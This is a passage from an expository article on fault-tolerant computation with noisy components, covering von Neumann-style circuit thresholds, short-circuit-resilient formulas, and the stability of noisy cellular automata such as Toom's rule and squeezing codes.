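Every formula is a circuit, so circuits can tolerate at least the rates in the middle column. It is not known whether sharing outputs lets them tolerate more. In April 2026, *Reliable Remote Inference from Unreliable Components* used a version of the bound in the right column to limit what a receiver built from noisy gates can compute. Lee, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Doeblin Curves*, derive limits for gates whose wires carry one of q values instead of a bit.

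These bounds also apply to cellular automata. If each cell of a two-state automaton reads k cells, then t steps of the automaton form a circuit of k-input gates with depth t. So if independent faults flip each update with probability above 21.1%, no rule that reads three cells, including Toom's, can keep a bit readable from a single cell.

Hajek and Weller's formulas work for ε up to 1/6, provided every gate fails with probability exactly ε. Unger (2010) objects that a manufacturer who can only make unreliable gates would then have to make them all equally unreliable. Evans and Pippenger concede that, for some inputs, their formulas may err more often if the gates fail less often, because the design relies on errors cancelling. An adversary who may withhold faults could exploit that. If ε is only an upper limit on the fault rate, formulas built from three-input gates are known to work up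 to 0.08415, about half of 1/6.

### How many extra gates does reliability cost?

Multiplexing needs bundles whose size grows with the logarithm of the number of operations, so a circuit of s gates becomes one of order s log s. Pippenger (1985) showed in *On Networks of Noisy Gates* that a constant-factor increase in gates is enough for almost all functions of n bits. But a typical function needs an enormous circuit even with reliable gates, and the functions people want to compute are rarely typical.

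For some functions, the logarithmic factor is unavoidable. A function's sensitivity is the largest number of bits in any one input that would each change the output if flipped alone. A function of sensitivity s needs at least on the order of s log s noisy gates. Roughly, this is because if an input bit feeds only r gates, they all fail together with probability εʳ, and with s such bits, this is likely to happen to at least one of them unless r grows with log s. The parity of n bits, which says whether the number of 1s is odd, has sensitivity n. OR does too, as *Lower Bounds for Noisy Boolean Decision Trees* points out, so even checking whether n bits include a 1 takes on the order of n log n noisy gates.

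Dobrushin and Ortyukov stated this lower bound in 1977. Pippenger, Stamoulis and Tsitsiklis (1991) found part of the proof faulty and repaired it for the parity function in *On a lower bound*. Gács and Gál (1994) proved the full statement in *Lower bounds for the complexity of reliable Boolean circuits with noisy gates*.

Much less is known about how much extra time error correction takes. According to Hajek and Weller, devoting about 31% of a design's layers to correction is enough at a fault rate of one in a thousand, while the best lower bound they had was 0.2%.

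### When an adversary picks the faulty gates

Von Neumann called a constant fault rate unrealistic, because a gate's failures might depend on its inputs, its history or its surroundings, and might differ from gate to gate. He did not analyze these cases, and he did not consider faults aimed at particular gates.

Multiplexing is weak against an adversary who can choose which gates fail. A computer with 2,500 tubes would have about 105 million gates once multiplexed. If each gate fails with probability ε = 0.005, the computer withstands about 525,000 random faults every 5 microseconds. The adversary needs to corrupt only the 14,000 gates that drive one bundle. If they all output the wrong bit, they reverse the bundle's message, and the restoring stages that follow will preserve the reversed message.

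If a circuit has a single output wire, an adversary can make its output wrong by flipping the last gate. Kleitman, Leighton and Ma, in *On the Design of Reliable Boolean Circuits That Contain Partially Unreliable Gates*, therefore restricted what a fault can do. In their short-circuit model, a faulty gate outputs the value of one of its inputs. A faulty AND gate can act as an OR gate, but any faulty gate is still correct when its inputs agree. Some common hardware failures, such as broken connections, behave this way. A circuit of s gates can be made to survive any k such faults using on the order of ks + k^(log₂ 3) gates, where log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585. They also proved that, for any function that depends on its inputs, tolerating k faults takes at least on the order of k log k / log log k gates.

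Later work allows a constant fraction of faults on every path from an input to the output. Some limit per path is necessary, because an adversary who controls every gate on a path can connect the output directly to one input. In *Formulas Resilient to Short-Circuit Errors*, Kalai, Lewko and Rao convert any formula into one that still computes correctly with faults in just under a tenth of the gates on each path, even if the adversary sees the formula and the input before choosing the faults.

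Their proof turns the formula into a conversation. Alice holds an input on which the function is 1, Bob holds one on which it is 0, and they want to find a position where the two inputs differ. They start at the output gate and walk towards the inputs. At an OR gate, Alice picks a branch that is 1 on her input. At an AND gate, Bob picks a branch that is 0 on his. The branch they follow always has different values on the two inputs, so they end at a bit that differs. A short-circuited gate amounts to an adversary overruling one of these choices. Methods for communicating over a noisy line let Alice and Bob notice the wrong turn and go back, and the corrected conversation translates into a resilient formula. In *Optimal Short-Circuit Resilient Formulas*, Braverman, Efremenko and colleagues raised the tolerable fraction to one fifth, beyond which the formula would have to grow exponentially.

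General circuits are harder because many paths can lead to the same gate, and going back requires a record of the path taken. *Circuits Resilient to Short-Circuit Errors* (Efremenko, Haeupler and colleagues, 2022) shows how to convert a circuit of s gates and depth d into one that tolerates faults in up to 1/51 of the gates on every path. The new circuit has about s^(O(log d)) gates, which is more than any polynomial in s if d grows with s. The paper conjectures that a polynomial number of gates is not enough.

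Kalai and Saxena (2025), in *Polynomial Size, Short-Circuit Resilient Circuits for NC*, disproved this conjecture for circuits whose depth is at most a power of the logarithm of their size. Their version of the conversation stores little more than the current position, one candidate for the next position, and a confidence counter. It moves on only when the counter is high enough. If it moves on wrongly, it starts again from the beginning. The required confidence grows exponentially with depth, which makes the new circuit deep but keeps its size polynomial. The conjecture remains open for deeper circuits.

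Short circuits are a much milder attack than the ones used against cellular automata. An adversary who can put a cell into any state can cause an error even when all the cell's neighbours agree, which a short circuit never does. Efremenko and colleagues also describe a model closer to this kind of attack, in which the adversary may arbitrarily corrupt a small fraction of the gates in each layer. Resilient circuits exist in that model for symmetric functions, whose value depends only on how many inputs are 1, but they compute a loosened version of the function and may be wrong on many inputs.

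### Perfect wires

In von Neumann's model, only gates fail. A wire carries its bit instantly and without error to every gate it reaches, however far away, and the shuffle in each restoring stage relies on this. A cube packed with 20,000 gates has about 27 along each edge, and a good shuffle sends many wires across much of the cube, so wire length grows roughly as the cube root of N.

Suppose a signal has to travel through relays instead, one for each unit of distance, and each relay is as faulty as a gate. At ε = 0.005, a bit that has passed through 20 relays is wrong 9% of the time. Even two relays and the gate they lead to have a combined fault rate of 1.5%, which is above multiplexing's limit of 1.07%. More reliable parts only postpone the problem, because longer computations need larger bundles, which need longer wires. Restoring the signal along the way doesn't help either, because every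 restoring stage needs a shuffle with its own long wires.

The shuffle is useful because it draws the three inputs of each vote from all over the bundle, so errors in one place are mixed with correct values from elsewhere. Keeping the wires short removes this benefit, because if each gate votes only on nearby wires, the gates deep inside a large solid region of wrong values receive only wrong inputs.

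The circuit's layout must also be correct from the start and stay correct. Gács classes von Neumann's circuit among "inhomogeneous devices", and nothing in it repairs a misplaced wire. The theory hardly deals with lasting damage to gates, because the later bounds concern circuits without loops, where each gate acts only once. In a machine that uses the same parts at every step, a damaged part can keep causing errors.

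A cellular automaton needs no long wires or special layout, but its rule has to remove large regions of errors using only nearby cells. Gács (1986) achieved this for a line of cells, using blocks of cells that simulate the cells of a larger automaton.

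## Why do most cellular automata forget under noise?

Random faults eventually produce islands (finite regions of wrong states surrounded by correct ones) of every size. A reliable rule has to shrink islands faster than faults create and enlarge them. Few rules do this, and it is hardest in one dimension.

### The edge of an island

Suppose every cell should be 0 and faults have produced a long island of 1s:

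```
0 0 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 0 0
```

When an island of 1s appears on a line where every cell should be 0, the boundary at its left end, with 0s on the left and 1s on the right, should move right to erase the island. The same pattern occurs at the right end of an island of 0s on a line where every cell should be 1, but there the boundary should move left. The nearby states are the same in both cases, so a local rule has to treat them the same way.

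Let u be the average speed of a boundary with 0s on its left and 1s on its right, and v the speed of the opposite boundary, with motion to the right counted as positive. An island of 1s changes its length by v − u per step, and an island of 0s by u − v, so if one kind of island shrinks, the other grows. A rule that turns every cell to 0 easily protects that value, but a memory has to protect both values. Gács concludes that on a line the missing information has to come from a non-local organisation of the cells.

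### Majority voting on a line

Under the three-cell majority rule, u and v are both zero, so only faults move the boundaries. A fault in either of the two 1s nearest to a boundary moves it one cell into the 1s, and a fault in either of the two nearest 0s moves it one cell into the 0s. The rule corrects isolated faults further away.

If faults flip 0s and 1s equally often, each boundary moves in a random walk. At one fault per thousand updates, it moves about once every 250 steps, in either direction, so it takes about 2.5 million steps to wander 100 cells. Most small islands disappear when their two boundaries meet, but about one in n grows to n cells first. Large islands therefore usually grow from pairs of faults, since this is far more likely than n faults occurring in the same step.

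Biased noise is worse because, if faults only turn 0s into 1s, an island of 1s can only grow. Each pair of neighbouring 1s then expands by about one cell every 250 steps until it merges with other islands.

Taking the majority over more cells only delays the problem. If each cell takes the majority of the 2r + 1 cells within distance r, an island needs r + 1 cells to survive without further faults. Faults still produce islands of this size at a fixed rate, regardless of the line's length.

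Lawrence Gray proved that monotone rules on a line, which include all majority votes, cannot eliminate large islands fast enough. Gács also reports proofs that the one-dimensional majority rule forgets its start under noise. In *Transfer matrix analysis of one-dimensional majority cellular automata with thermal noise*, Lemoy, Mozeika and Seki (2013) describe how thermal noise eventually brings the three-cell version to an equilibrium controlled by temperature.

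### Symmetric voting in the plane

On a plane, the edge of an island can curve, which gives a local rule some of the information it lacks on a line. A cell on the edge of a disc has slightly fewer neighbours inside the disc than outside, so a vote tends to favour the state outside.

Local majority voting can fail to remove errors. Suppose each cell takes the majority among itself and its neighbours to the north, south, east and west. Bušić, Fatès and colleagues point out in *Density classification on infinite lattices and trees* that even a 2 by 2 square of wrong cells then stays forever, without any further faults. Each cell in the square gets three wrong votes out of five, its own and those of two neighbours. Larger rectangles stay for the same reason.

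Faults can wear away the corners, but Gács estimates that the radius r of a large disc of 1s then shrinks only at a speed of about 1/r. If faults turn 0s into 1s with probability ε and never do the reverse, they push the edge outward at a speed of about ε. The radius therefore changes at a speed of about

ε − 1/r.

A disc with a radius above 1/ε grows, even if all cells started at 0. At ε = 1/1,000, a disc of radius 1/ε covers about three million cells. Discs this large are extremely rare, but on an infinite plane some always exist, and they spread over everything else. This argument is heuristic and does not prove that the rule forgets.

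The Ising model, physicists' standard model of a magnet, behaves in the same way. Each site of a grid points up or down, and neighbouring sites that disagree cost energy. A magnetic field of strength h lowers the energy of every site that points up. A droplet of up sites with radius r, surrounded by down sites, has an energy of about

2πrσ − πr²h,

where σ is the energy cost per unit length of its edge. Small droplets lower their energy by shrinking, while those with a radius above σ/h lower it by growing. The bias of the noise plays the role of the field, and in both models the critical radius is inversely proportional to the bias. However weak the field is, a large enough droplet of the favoured state grows.

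Gács expects symmetric voting to preserve a bit when the noise is unbiased, but no one has proved this for the synchronous automaton. The known proof is for cells that update at random moments, with probabilities chosen to reproduce the Ising model exactly.

### A rule that removes islands on a line

An eroder is a rule that, without faults, removes every finite island in finite time. The speed argument seems to rule out an eroder for both values on a line, but it assumes that each boundary stays a simple boundary. Péter Gács, Georgii Kurdyumov and Leonid Levin found a two-state rule that avoids this assumption:

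- A cell in state 1 takes the majority among itself and the cells one and three places to its right.
- A cell in state 0 takes the majority among itself and the cells one and three places to its left.

Here the rule removes an island of six 1s, with dots for 0s:

```
time 0:  . 1 1 1 1 1 1 . . . . . . . . .
time 1:  . 1 1 1 1 1 . 1 . . . . . . . .
time 2:  . 1 1 1 1 . 1 . 1 . . . . . . .
time 3:  . 1 1 1 . 1 . 1 . 1 . . . . . .
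time 4:  . 1 1 . 1 . 1 . 1 . 1 . . . . .
time 5:  . 1 . . . 1 . 1 . 1 . 1 . . . .
time 6:  . . . . . . . . 1 . 1 . 1 . . .
time 7:  . . . . . . . . . . . 1 . 1 . .
time 8:  . . . . . . . . . . . . . . 1 .
time 9:  . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . .
```

The left boundary of the island does not move at first. The right boundary opens into a region of alternating 1s and 0s, which expands by one cell per step in both directions and replaces the solid block of 1s from the right. Once the block is gone, the alternating region has 0s on both sides. Its left edge then moves right at three cells per step while its right edge still moves at one, so the region disappears. An island of n ≥ 3 cells is gone after 2n − 3 steps.

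Swapping both 0 with 1 and left with right leaves the rule unchanged, so the rule also removes islands of 0s from a line of 1s. In that case, the alternating region ends up between 1s, and its right edge moves left at three cells per step. The region thus delays the outcome until the states on both sides match.

The rule was originally a candidate for preserving information under noise. Desa and Maes (1992) proved that it is an eroder for exactly two unchanging configurations, and gave the best possible estimates of how long erosion takes. However, an eroder only has to remove a finite island from an otherwise perfect line, while under noise new faults occur during the removal. Gács reports a proof that the rule forgets under strongly biased noise, but this does not settle whether it forgets under unbiased noise.

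Random errors are hard to analyse even when they occur only in the starting configuration, because they produce infinitely many islands. Bušić and colleagues conjecture that, if each cell starts as 1 with probability p, the rule leads to all 0s for p < 1/2 and to all 1s for p > 1/2. They knew of no rule on an infinite line for which this property had been proved.

### The positive rates conjecture

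The failure of simple rules on a line led mathematicians to conjecture that every one-dimensional automaton with positive rates is ergodic, and so cannot store even one bit forever. This is called the positive rates conjecture. A noisy automaton has positive rates if any cell can change to any state.

Probabilists who studied interacting particle systems, in which cells update at random moments, had several reasons to believe the conjecture. Marsan and colleagues mention the Ising model. On a line, reversing a block of sites creates only two disagreeing pairs of neighbours, however long the block is, so heat eventually reverses blocks of every length. On a plane, the number of such pairs grows with the block's perimeter, and at low temperature the model has two stable phases. There were also proofs for special cases, including Gray's 1982 proof for monotone two-state systems with nearest-neighbour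 interactions and random update times.

Ergodicity is still unproved for some very simple automata. Marcovici, Sablik and Taati (2017), in *Ergodicity of some classes of cellular automata subject to noise*, consider two-state automata on a line in which each cell reads two cells and treats them symmetrically. Three probabilities describe such an automaton, so each automaton is a point in a cube. Standard methods prove ergodicity in more than 90% of the cube's volume, but they fail near some of its edges, where the automata are almost deterministic.

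Gács disproved the conjecture by constructing a one-dimensional automaton that keeps its information at low noise. His construction is very complicated, and Marcovici and colleagues knew of no other one-dimensional rule that does this.

### Rules that forget under the slightest noise

Marcovici and colleagues proved that several large families of rules forget at any positive noise rate, or at any sufficiently small one. These families forget for different reasons.

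Some rules erase information even without faults. A nilpotent rule turns every configuration into the same uniform one within a fixed number N of steps, so under noise a cell's state depends mostly on faults during the last N steps. Other rules have a spreading state, which a cell adopts whenever any cell in its neighbourhood has it. Faults keep introducing this state across the grid, and it overwrites whatever was there. For such rules on a line, *Strong stochastic stability of cellular automata* (Marsan and Sablik, 2024) bounds the long-run probability that a given cell is not in the spreading state by 27ε/(1 − 27ε) when the noise level ε is small. At ε = 1/1,000 this bound is 2.8%.

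Other rules lose information because they never remove faults. For example, in a rule where each cell adds the states of its neighbours modulo 2, changing any one input always changes the output. Correct neighbours therefore can't override a faulty one, and the randomness accumulates. *Reversible cellular automata in presence of noise rapidly forget everything* (Taati, 2021) proves a similar result for reversible rules, whose past can be computed from their present.

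Marcovici and Taati (2026), in *Positive-rate PCA and IPS with stationary Bernoulli measures are rapidly forgetful*, show more generally that an automaton forgets exponentially fast if it has positive rates and its dynamics leave some distribution with independent, identically distributed cells unchanged. The time a finite region takes to forget grows only with the logarithm of its diameter, so making the region a thousand times wider adds only a constant amount of time.

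### Every rule forgets at high noise

Marcovici and colleagues prove that enough noise makes any cellular automaton forget its initial state, including Gács's. A simple version of the argument works for noise that, with probability ε, replaces a cell's new state with a random one that does not depend on the cell's neighbours.

1. Suppose each cell reads three cells. The starting configuration can influence a cell at time t only through a chain of t updates, each of which reads the result of the one before.
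2. There are at most 3ᵗ such chains.
3. A chain carries information only if noise replaces none of its results, which has probability (1 − ε)ᵗ.
4. The probability that any chain carries information is therefore at most (3(1 − ε))ᵗ, which goes to zero if ε > 2/3.

At ε = 0.7, the bound is 0.9ᵗ, or less than one in 30,000 after 100 steps. For two states, a replacement rate of 2/3 means a third of all updates are wrong. The circuit bound of 21.1% is stricter in that case, but the argument above works for any number of states.

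### No algorithm identifies the stable behaviours

Marsan and Sablik prove that no algorithm can decide which behaviours of a rule survive a small amount of noise, for one natural version of this question. They consider a distribution of configurations that the fault-free rule leaves unchanged, and call it stochastically stable if it is a limit of the noisy automaton's unchanging distributions as the noise rate goes to zero. By building automata that simulate Turing machines, they show that stability under uniform noise is undecidable in general.

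Stability in this sense does not imply memory. Under a rule with a spreading state, the configuration with every cell in that state is stable because the noisy automaton forgets everything else.

Marcovici and colleagues give an algorithm that computes a noisy automaton's unchanging distribution to any desired accuracy. The automaton's transition probabilities must be computable, and it must be known in advance that the automaton has only one unchanging distribution.

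### An automaton that needs noise to remember

Marsan and colleagues constructed an automaton that remembers at one noise rate but forgets at all sufficiently low ones. Each cell has two layers. The first runs Gács's automaton, and the second usually holds a counter that cycles from 0 to k − 1. Whenever a counter reaches 0, it overwrites the cell's first layer with a fixed symbol. Gács's automaton can repair these erasures if they are scattered, but not if they hit many neighbouring cells at once.

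The second layer can also hold an arrow, which moves one cell to the right at every step. An arrow carries a timer and uses it to set the counter of each cell it leaves, so all the counters behind it show the same number at the same time. Faults create new arrows. Each arrow lasts at most ak steps, where a is a second fixed parameter, so with k = 10 and a = 2 it can synchronise up to 20 cells.

A synchronised zone wider than k cells blocks all information in the first layer. Information travels at most one cell per step, so it cannot cross the zone in the k steps between two erasures. The noise rate determines how long such zones last:

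- At low noise, arrows usually run their full course, and the zones they leave behind stay synchronised for a long time. To prove that the automaton forgets, Marsan and colleagues trace backwards in time which cells could have influenced a given cell. The zones push the two borders of this region towards each other until they cross, and then no cell of the starting configuration has any influence.
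- At the middle rate, faults often reset individual counters, so neighbouring counters fall out of step. The erasures are then scattered enough for Gács's automaton to repair.
- At high noise, the automaton forgets as every automaton does.

The proof uses a middle rate of 1/ln ln ln k, with k very large. For this rate to be as low as one in a thousand, k would have to be e^(e^(e^1000)). The proof establishes memory only at this rate, and there could be further changes between remembering and forgetting at other rates. The same is true of Gács's own automaton.

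Noise also stabilises the memory phase of a much simpler automaton, one of the rules that Pajouheshgar and colleagues found with neural networks. The tip of that phase is at a noise strength of about 0.4 and a bias of about 0.08.

Douglas and Mghirbi showed that quantum memories can alternate between remembering and forgetting infinitely often as the noise rate falls toward zero. Below every positive noise rate, each of their circuits has one range of rates where storage time grows without limit as the circuit gets larger, and another where it stays bounded. Reducing the noise in such a circuit can therefore destroy the memory, even when the noise is already very low.

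## How does Toom's rule protect information in two dimensions?

Under Toom's rule, each cell takes the majority value among itself, its northern neighbour and its eastern neighbour. Vasilyev, Petrovskaya and Pyatetski-Shapiro were the first to simulate the rule, in 1969. Andrei Toom heard of their work at a seminar and in 1974 published a method for proving that the rule preserves a stored bit under weak noise. *Peierls bounds from Toom contours* (Swart, Szabó and Toninelli, 2022) traces this history and restates Toom's later, more general theorem.

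### How a triangle disappears

Suppose every cell should be 0 and faults have produced a triangular island of 1s with its right angle in the south-west. This one has L = 4 cells along each short side, with north at the top and dots for 0s:

```
time 0      time 1      time 2      time 3      time 4
1 . . .     . . . .     . . . .     . . . .     . . . .
1 1 . .     1 . . .     . . . .     . . . .     . . . .
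1 1 1 .     1 1 . .     1 . . .     . . . .     . . . .
1 1 1 1     1 1 1 .     1 1 . .     1 . . .     . . . .
```

Each cell on the long side has 0s to its north and east, so it is outvoted two to one and becomes 0. Every other cell in the triangle has 1s in both places and stays 1. A 0 just west or just south of the triangle has only one 1 among its three votes, so it stays 0. The island loses one diagonal per step, so all L(L + 1)/2 of its cells are gone after L steps.

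Every finite island fits inside such a triangle. The rule is monotone, so removing 1s from the start never produces extra 1s later, and the island disappears at least as fast as the triangle around it. An n by n square fits into a triangle of side 2n − 1. Toom's rule therefore removes a 2 by 2 square in three steps, while the symmetric five-cell vote leaves it in place forever.

### Why the vote has to be lopsided

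On a line, islands of 1s and islands of 0s have the same two kinds of boundary. On a plane, a triangle of 1s can have western, southern and north-eastern edges. A triangle of 0s can have edges facing the same three ways, but the 0s and 1s are swapped, so the two triangles have six different kinds of boundary. A local rule can distinguish all six and shrink both triangles.

Toom's rule leaves vertical and horizontal boundaries in place, but moves a diagonal boundary running from north-west to south-east one step towards the south-west, regardless of which value is on which side. An island of either value therefore loses cells along its north-eastern edge. If it also has a diagonal edge in the south-west, that edge moves outward, but only as far as the corner of the surrounding triangle.

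A symmetric vote, in which the set of voters looks the same after a half turn, can't move a straight boundary. Turning the plane by 180 degrees and swapping 0s with 1s leaves the boundary looking the same but reverses any motion it had, so its speed must be zero. Only the curvature of an island's edge can shrink the island, which is why large islands shrink so slowly.

Pajouheshgar and colleagues studied rules in which all cells update together and each takes the majority over some subset of the 3 by 3 block around it. They proved that such a rule is a robust memory exactly when no half turn about a grid point leaves the set of voters unchanged. Symmetric voting can work on grids that do not fit into a flat plane. In *Fault Tolerance in Cellular Automata at Low Fault Rates*, McCann and Pippenger (2012) proved that it withstands transient faults on some grids in the hyperbolic plane, such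 as one where seven triangles meet at every corner.

The asymmetry also has to point the same way often enough. Suppose each cell picks one of the four versions of Toom's rule (north-east, north-west, south-west or south-east) at random at every step. Each version alone is an eroder, but if all four are equally likely, their asymmetries cancel on average. Swart and colleagues conjecture that this equal mixture cannot withstand noise. They expect a mixture to withstand noise if two opposite versions have different probabilities.

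Toom's rule also withstands weak biased noise because an island loses one diagonal per step whatever its size, and the noise only slows this shrinking. Under symmetric voting, biased faults make every large enough island grow. Gács shows a simulated island that still shrinks under Toom's rule when 4% of updates fail and every fault writes a 1.

### Toom's stability theorem

In 1980 Toom proved that a monotone eroder also withstands faults that keep arriving while it works. Call the all-0 configuration stable if, for every δ > 0, there is a fault rate ε > 0 at which each cell is wrong with probability at most δ at every time. For any monotone two-state rule that is not constant, on a grid of any dimension:

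- If the rule removes every finite island of 1s when there are no faults, the all-0 configuration is stable.
- If it does not, faults that write 1s at any positive rate eventually drive the share of 0s to zero.

The same holds with 0 and 1 exchanged. A memory has to pass the test for both values, and Toom's rule does because it treats them alike. The five-cell vote fails the test, so by the theorem it loses the stored information under noise that writes only one value, however rare the faults are. The picture of a growing disc suggested this result, and the theorem proves it.

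Toom also found a simple test for whether a rule removes every island of 1s. It uses the smallest sets of neighbours that force the output to 0 when all of them are 0. The rule removes every island exactly when the convex hulls of these sets, the smallest convex shapes containing them, have no point common to all. For Toom's rule, the sets are the three pairs of voters, and their hulls are the three sides of a triangle, which have no common point. For the five-cell vote, any three voters form such a set, and every hull contains the central cell, so some islands survive.

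The common point need not be a cell. Gács gives a rule whose two forcing sets are the diagonals of a square of four cells. The diagonals cross at the center of the square, where there is no cell, and the rule still fails to erode.

The test also explains why no monotone rule on a line erodes both islands of 1s and islands of 0s. To erode islands of 1s, the rule needs two sets of cells that force a 0, one lying entirely to the left of the other. Any set that forces a 1 must share a cell with each of them, since otherwise the output would have to be 0 and 1 at once. The hull of every set that forces a 1 therefore contains the gap between the two, so all these hulls overlap there and islands of 0s can survive.

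Swart and colleagues note that if rules need not be monotone, no algorithm can decide in general whether a rule is an eroder, even in one dimension. The restriction to two states also matters, because Toom found monotone three-state eroders that noise destabilises.

### The greedy adversary

The theorem covers even the adversary in Pippenger and McCann's model, who knows in advance where faults can occur. This knowledge doesn't help against a monotone rule, because the best strategy on a grid that starts with 0s is to write a 1 at every opportunity.

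The proof compares two histories with the same opportunities for corruption, one with a greedy adversary that writes a 1 at every opportunity and one with an adversary that follows any plan. Both grids start with all 0s. Suppose that at time t the greedy grid has a 1 wherever the other grid does. At the next step, this remains true wherever the adversary has an opportunity, because the greedy adversary writes a 1 there. All other cells follow the rule, which is monotone, so extra 1s in the greedy grid cannot turn a cell's next value from 1 to 0. By induction, the greedy grid has a 1 wherever the other grid does at all times.

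This strategy is the best attack on every cell at every time, so we only need to study the random process in which each cell becomes 1 with probability ε and otherwise follows the rule. For a grid that starts with 1s, the worst process writes 0s. Toom's rule is self-dual, meaning that flipping all its inputs flips its output, so the two processes are the same with 0s and 1s swapped, and one analysis covers both. That analysis also covers every bias in the noise, since writing only wrong values is the most extreme bias.

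The argument fails without monotonicity. For example, if each cell adds its neighbours' states modulo 2, a second wrong input can cancel the first, so the adversary may do better by corrupting fewer cells than it could.

### Counting explanations

To prove that Toom's rule is stable, it remains to bound the probability that a given cell is 1 in this greedy process. Gács (2021), in *A new version of Toom's proof*, does so by tracing each wrong cell back to the faults that caused it:

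1. If a cell is 1 and had no fault, at least two of the three cells it read one step earlier were 1. Pick two of them as its explanation.
2. Explain those cells in the same way. All cells started at 0, so every branch ends at a fault.
3. From these branches, build a connected tree in space-time. If it contains n faults, it can be chosen to have at most 4(n − 1) edges.
4. On a plane, each point of space-time has at most r = 12 neighbours to which an edge can lead. There are then at most 2r(16r⁸)ⁿ⁻¹ possible trees with n faults.
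5. The n faults of a given tree all occur with probability at most εⁿ. Adding up all trees gives at most 2rε(1 + 16r⁸ε + (16r⁸ε)² + …).

If ε is below 1/(32r⁸), or about 7 × 10⁻¹¹, each term in the bracket is at most half the previous one, so a cell is wrong with probability below 4rε, which is 48ε.

The third step uses the geometry of Toom's rule to limit how long an explanation a few faults can have. Without a limit, there would be too many trees for the sum to stay small. This happens under the five-cell vote, where four faults in a square can explain a wrong cell a million steps later. Under Toom's rule, triangles shrink as time runs forward, so an explanation spreads out by one diagonal per step as it is traced back. A single fault has no width, so the spread has to come from gaps between different faults, and a long explanation needs many faults.

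The fifth step uses only the probability that every point in a given set is a fault, so the proof also covers the looser variant of ε-bounded faults. Physicists call this kind of sum a Peierls argument, after Peierls's proof that the Ising model has two phases.

Swart and colleagues replaced the trees with directed graphs that have several types of edge, which they call Toom contours. By counting these contours, they first proved that Toom's rule works up to a fault rate of 3⁻²¹, about 10⁻¹⁰. In *Peierls bounds from random Toom contours*, Swart, Szabó and Toninelli (2025) estimated the sum over contours using randomly built ones and raised the proven rate to 1/12,000. They also constructed a partly random automaton that they believe is stable, but the method cannot prove this because the sum is infinite at every positive fault rate.

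### Proved and simulated fault rates

The table gives the highest fault rates for which Swart and colleagues have a proof, next to the limits they found by simulation. All faults write the wrong value.

| Rule | Proved | Simulated limit |
|---|---|---|
| Toom's rule | 0.000083 | 0.053 |
| A cell becomes 1 if it is 1 already, or if its northern and eastern neighbours both are | 0.016 | 0.105 |
| On a triangular grid, a cell votes with two of three evenly spaced neighbours, chosen at random | 7.7 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.031 |

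For Toom's rule, the simulated limit is about 640 times the proved one. The second rule has a better proof because its erosion needs only two opposite directions instead of three, which leaves simpler contours to count. But the second rule can't store a bit because it protects only the value 1. If a single fault writes a 1 into a grid of 0s, the rule never corrects it.

The simulated limits come from measuring how fast the edge of a large region moves at different fault rates. Starting with a uniform grid and waiting for it to fail tends to overestimate the limit, because a grid that will eventually lose its information can look stable for a very long time. Charles Bennett's simulations in the 1980s, which Gács and Reif report, had already put the limit for Toom's rule near 0.05.

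### The error bound for the three-dimensional computer

In Gács and Reif's three-dimensional computer, each cell of a one-dimensional machine has a whole plane of copies. At every step, Toom's rule acts within the planes before the machine's own rule acts across them. Toom's theorem does not apply directly, because the machine's cells may have many states and its rule need not be monotone. Miękisz and Taati (2025), in *Quasicrystalline Gibbs states in 4-dimensional lattice-gas models with finite-range interactions*, solve this problem by tracking only errors. They mark a cell 1 if it may differ from its correct state and 0 otherwise. Without a fault, a cell can become wrong only if, in at least one of the planes it reads, two of the three cells in the majority vote are wrong. This condition is a monotone two-state rule, whatever the machine computes.

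The new rule is also an eroder. Suppose all the errors lie in a prism that extends across several planes and has a triangular cross-section. At each step, the machine's rule can carry errors one plane further and lengthen the prism, but Toom's rule removes a diagonal from the triangle in every plane. If the triangle has L diagonals, no errors remain after L steps, however long the prism has become. By Toom's theorem, every computation on infinite planes is therefore reliable if the fault rate is low enough.

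For finite planes there is an explicit bound. Suppose the original machine has S cells and runs for T steps, and each plane is a torus of m by m cells. Gács's 2021 theorem says that a given cell is wrong at the end with probability at most

96ε + ST · 48m² · (1152 ε^(1/12))ᵐ.

The first term covers small islands that the rule has not yet removed, and it does not grow with the length of the computation. The second term covers explanations large enough to wrap around a plane. It grows in proportion to ST but falls exponentially with m, so planes of side proportional to log(ST) are enough.

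The theorem holds for any ε below about 3 × 10⁻¹³, but the second term shrinks with m only if ε is below about 2 × 10⁻³⁷. With ε = 10⁻⁴⁸, a million cells and a trillion steps, planes of 50 by 50 cells keep the second term below 10⁻²³. Running the machine ten times longer requires about one more row and column per plane.

Nobody believes the error rate ε must be as low as the proofs require. Gács and Reif's original proof required ε below 10⁻²⁸, a bound they called "ridiculously small". In a note added before publication, they reported that Piotr Berman had raised the bound to 10⁻⁷ by adapting Toom's proof to finite planes.

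The same bound means that a plane's lifetime grows at least exponentially with its side length. Under one-sided noise, it cannot grow faster than that. Suppose all m cells in one row of a torus turn to 1 in the same step. Each has a 1 to its east, so the row survives even without further faults. If another fault turns a cell just south of the row to 1, its western neighbour has 1s to its north and east and changes too. The error spreads west around the torus until that row is also full, and further faults fill the plane row by row. Independent faults fill a row about once every 1/(mεᵐ) steps, so the lifetime is at most roughly exponential in m.

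All these guarantees assume that cells update at the same time and that faults are transient. McCann proved that Toom's rule fails at any positive rate if some cells are permanently corrupted.

### Squeezing codes

For decades, Toom's rule was almost the only simple memory of this kind that anyone had studied closely. Lake and Ro (2025), in *Squeezing codes*, introduced a family that removes islands by flattening them. Their R code alternates between two kinds of step:

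- In an OR step, a cell becomes 1 if it or its eastern or western neighbour is 1.
- In an AND step, a cell becomes 1 only if it and its northern and southern neighbours are all 1.

Here the code removes a droplet of nine 1s from a grid of 0s:

```
start            after OR         after AND        after OR         after AND
. . 1 1 1 . .    . 1 1 1 1 1 .    . . . . . . .    . . . . . . .    . . . . . . .
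. . 1 1 1 . .    . 1 1 1 1 1 .    . 1 1 1 1 1 .    1 1 1 1 1 1 1    . . . . . . .
. . 1 1 1 . .    . 1 1 1 1 1 .    . . . . . . .    . . . . . . .    . . . . . . .
```

The first step raises the number of wrong cells from 9 to 15. But each pair of steps makes a rectangle two cells wider and two cells lower, so a droplet h cells high is gone within h + 1 steps, whatever its width. A droplet of 0s among 1s shrinks from its eastern and western edges instead of its northern and southern ones. AND steps make it taller, and OR steps make it narrower until it vanishes.

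An OR step followed by an AND step is equivalent to a single monotone rule that reads a 3 by 3 block. This rule erodes both kinds of island, so Toom's theorem implies that the R code is a robust memory when all cells update together. *Renormalization for Robust Memory without Synchronization* (Chakraborty and Lee, 2026) proves that the code also works without a common clock.

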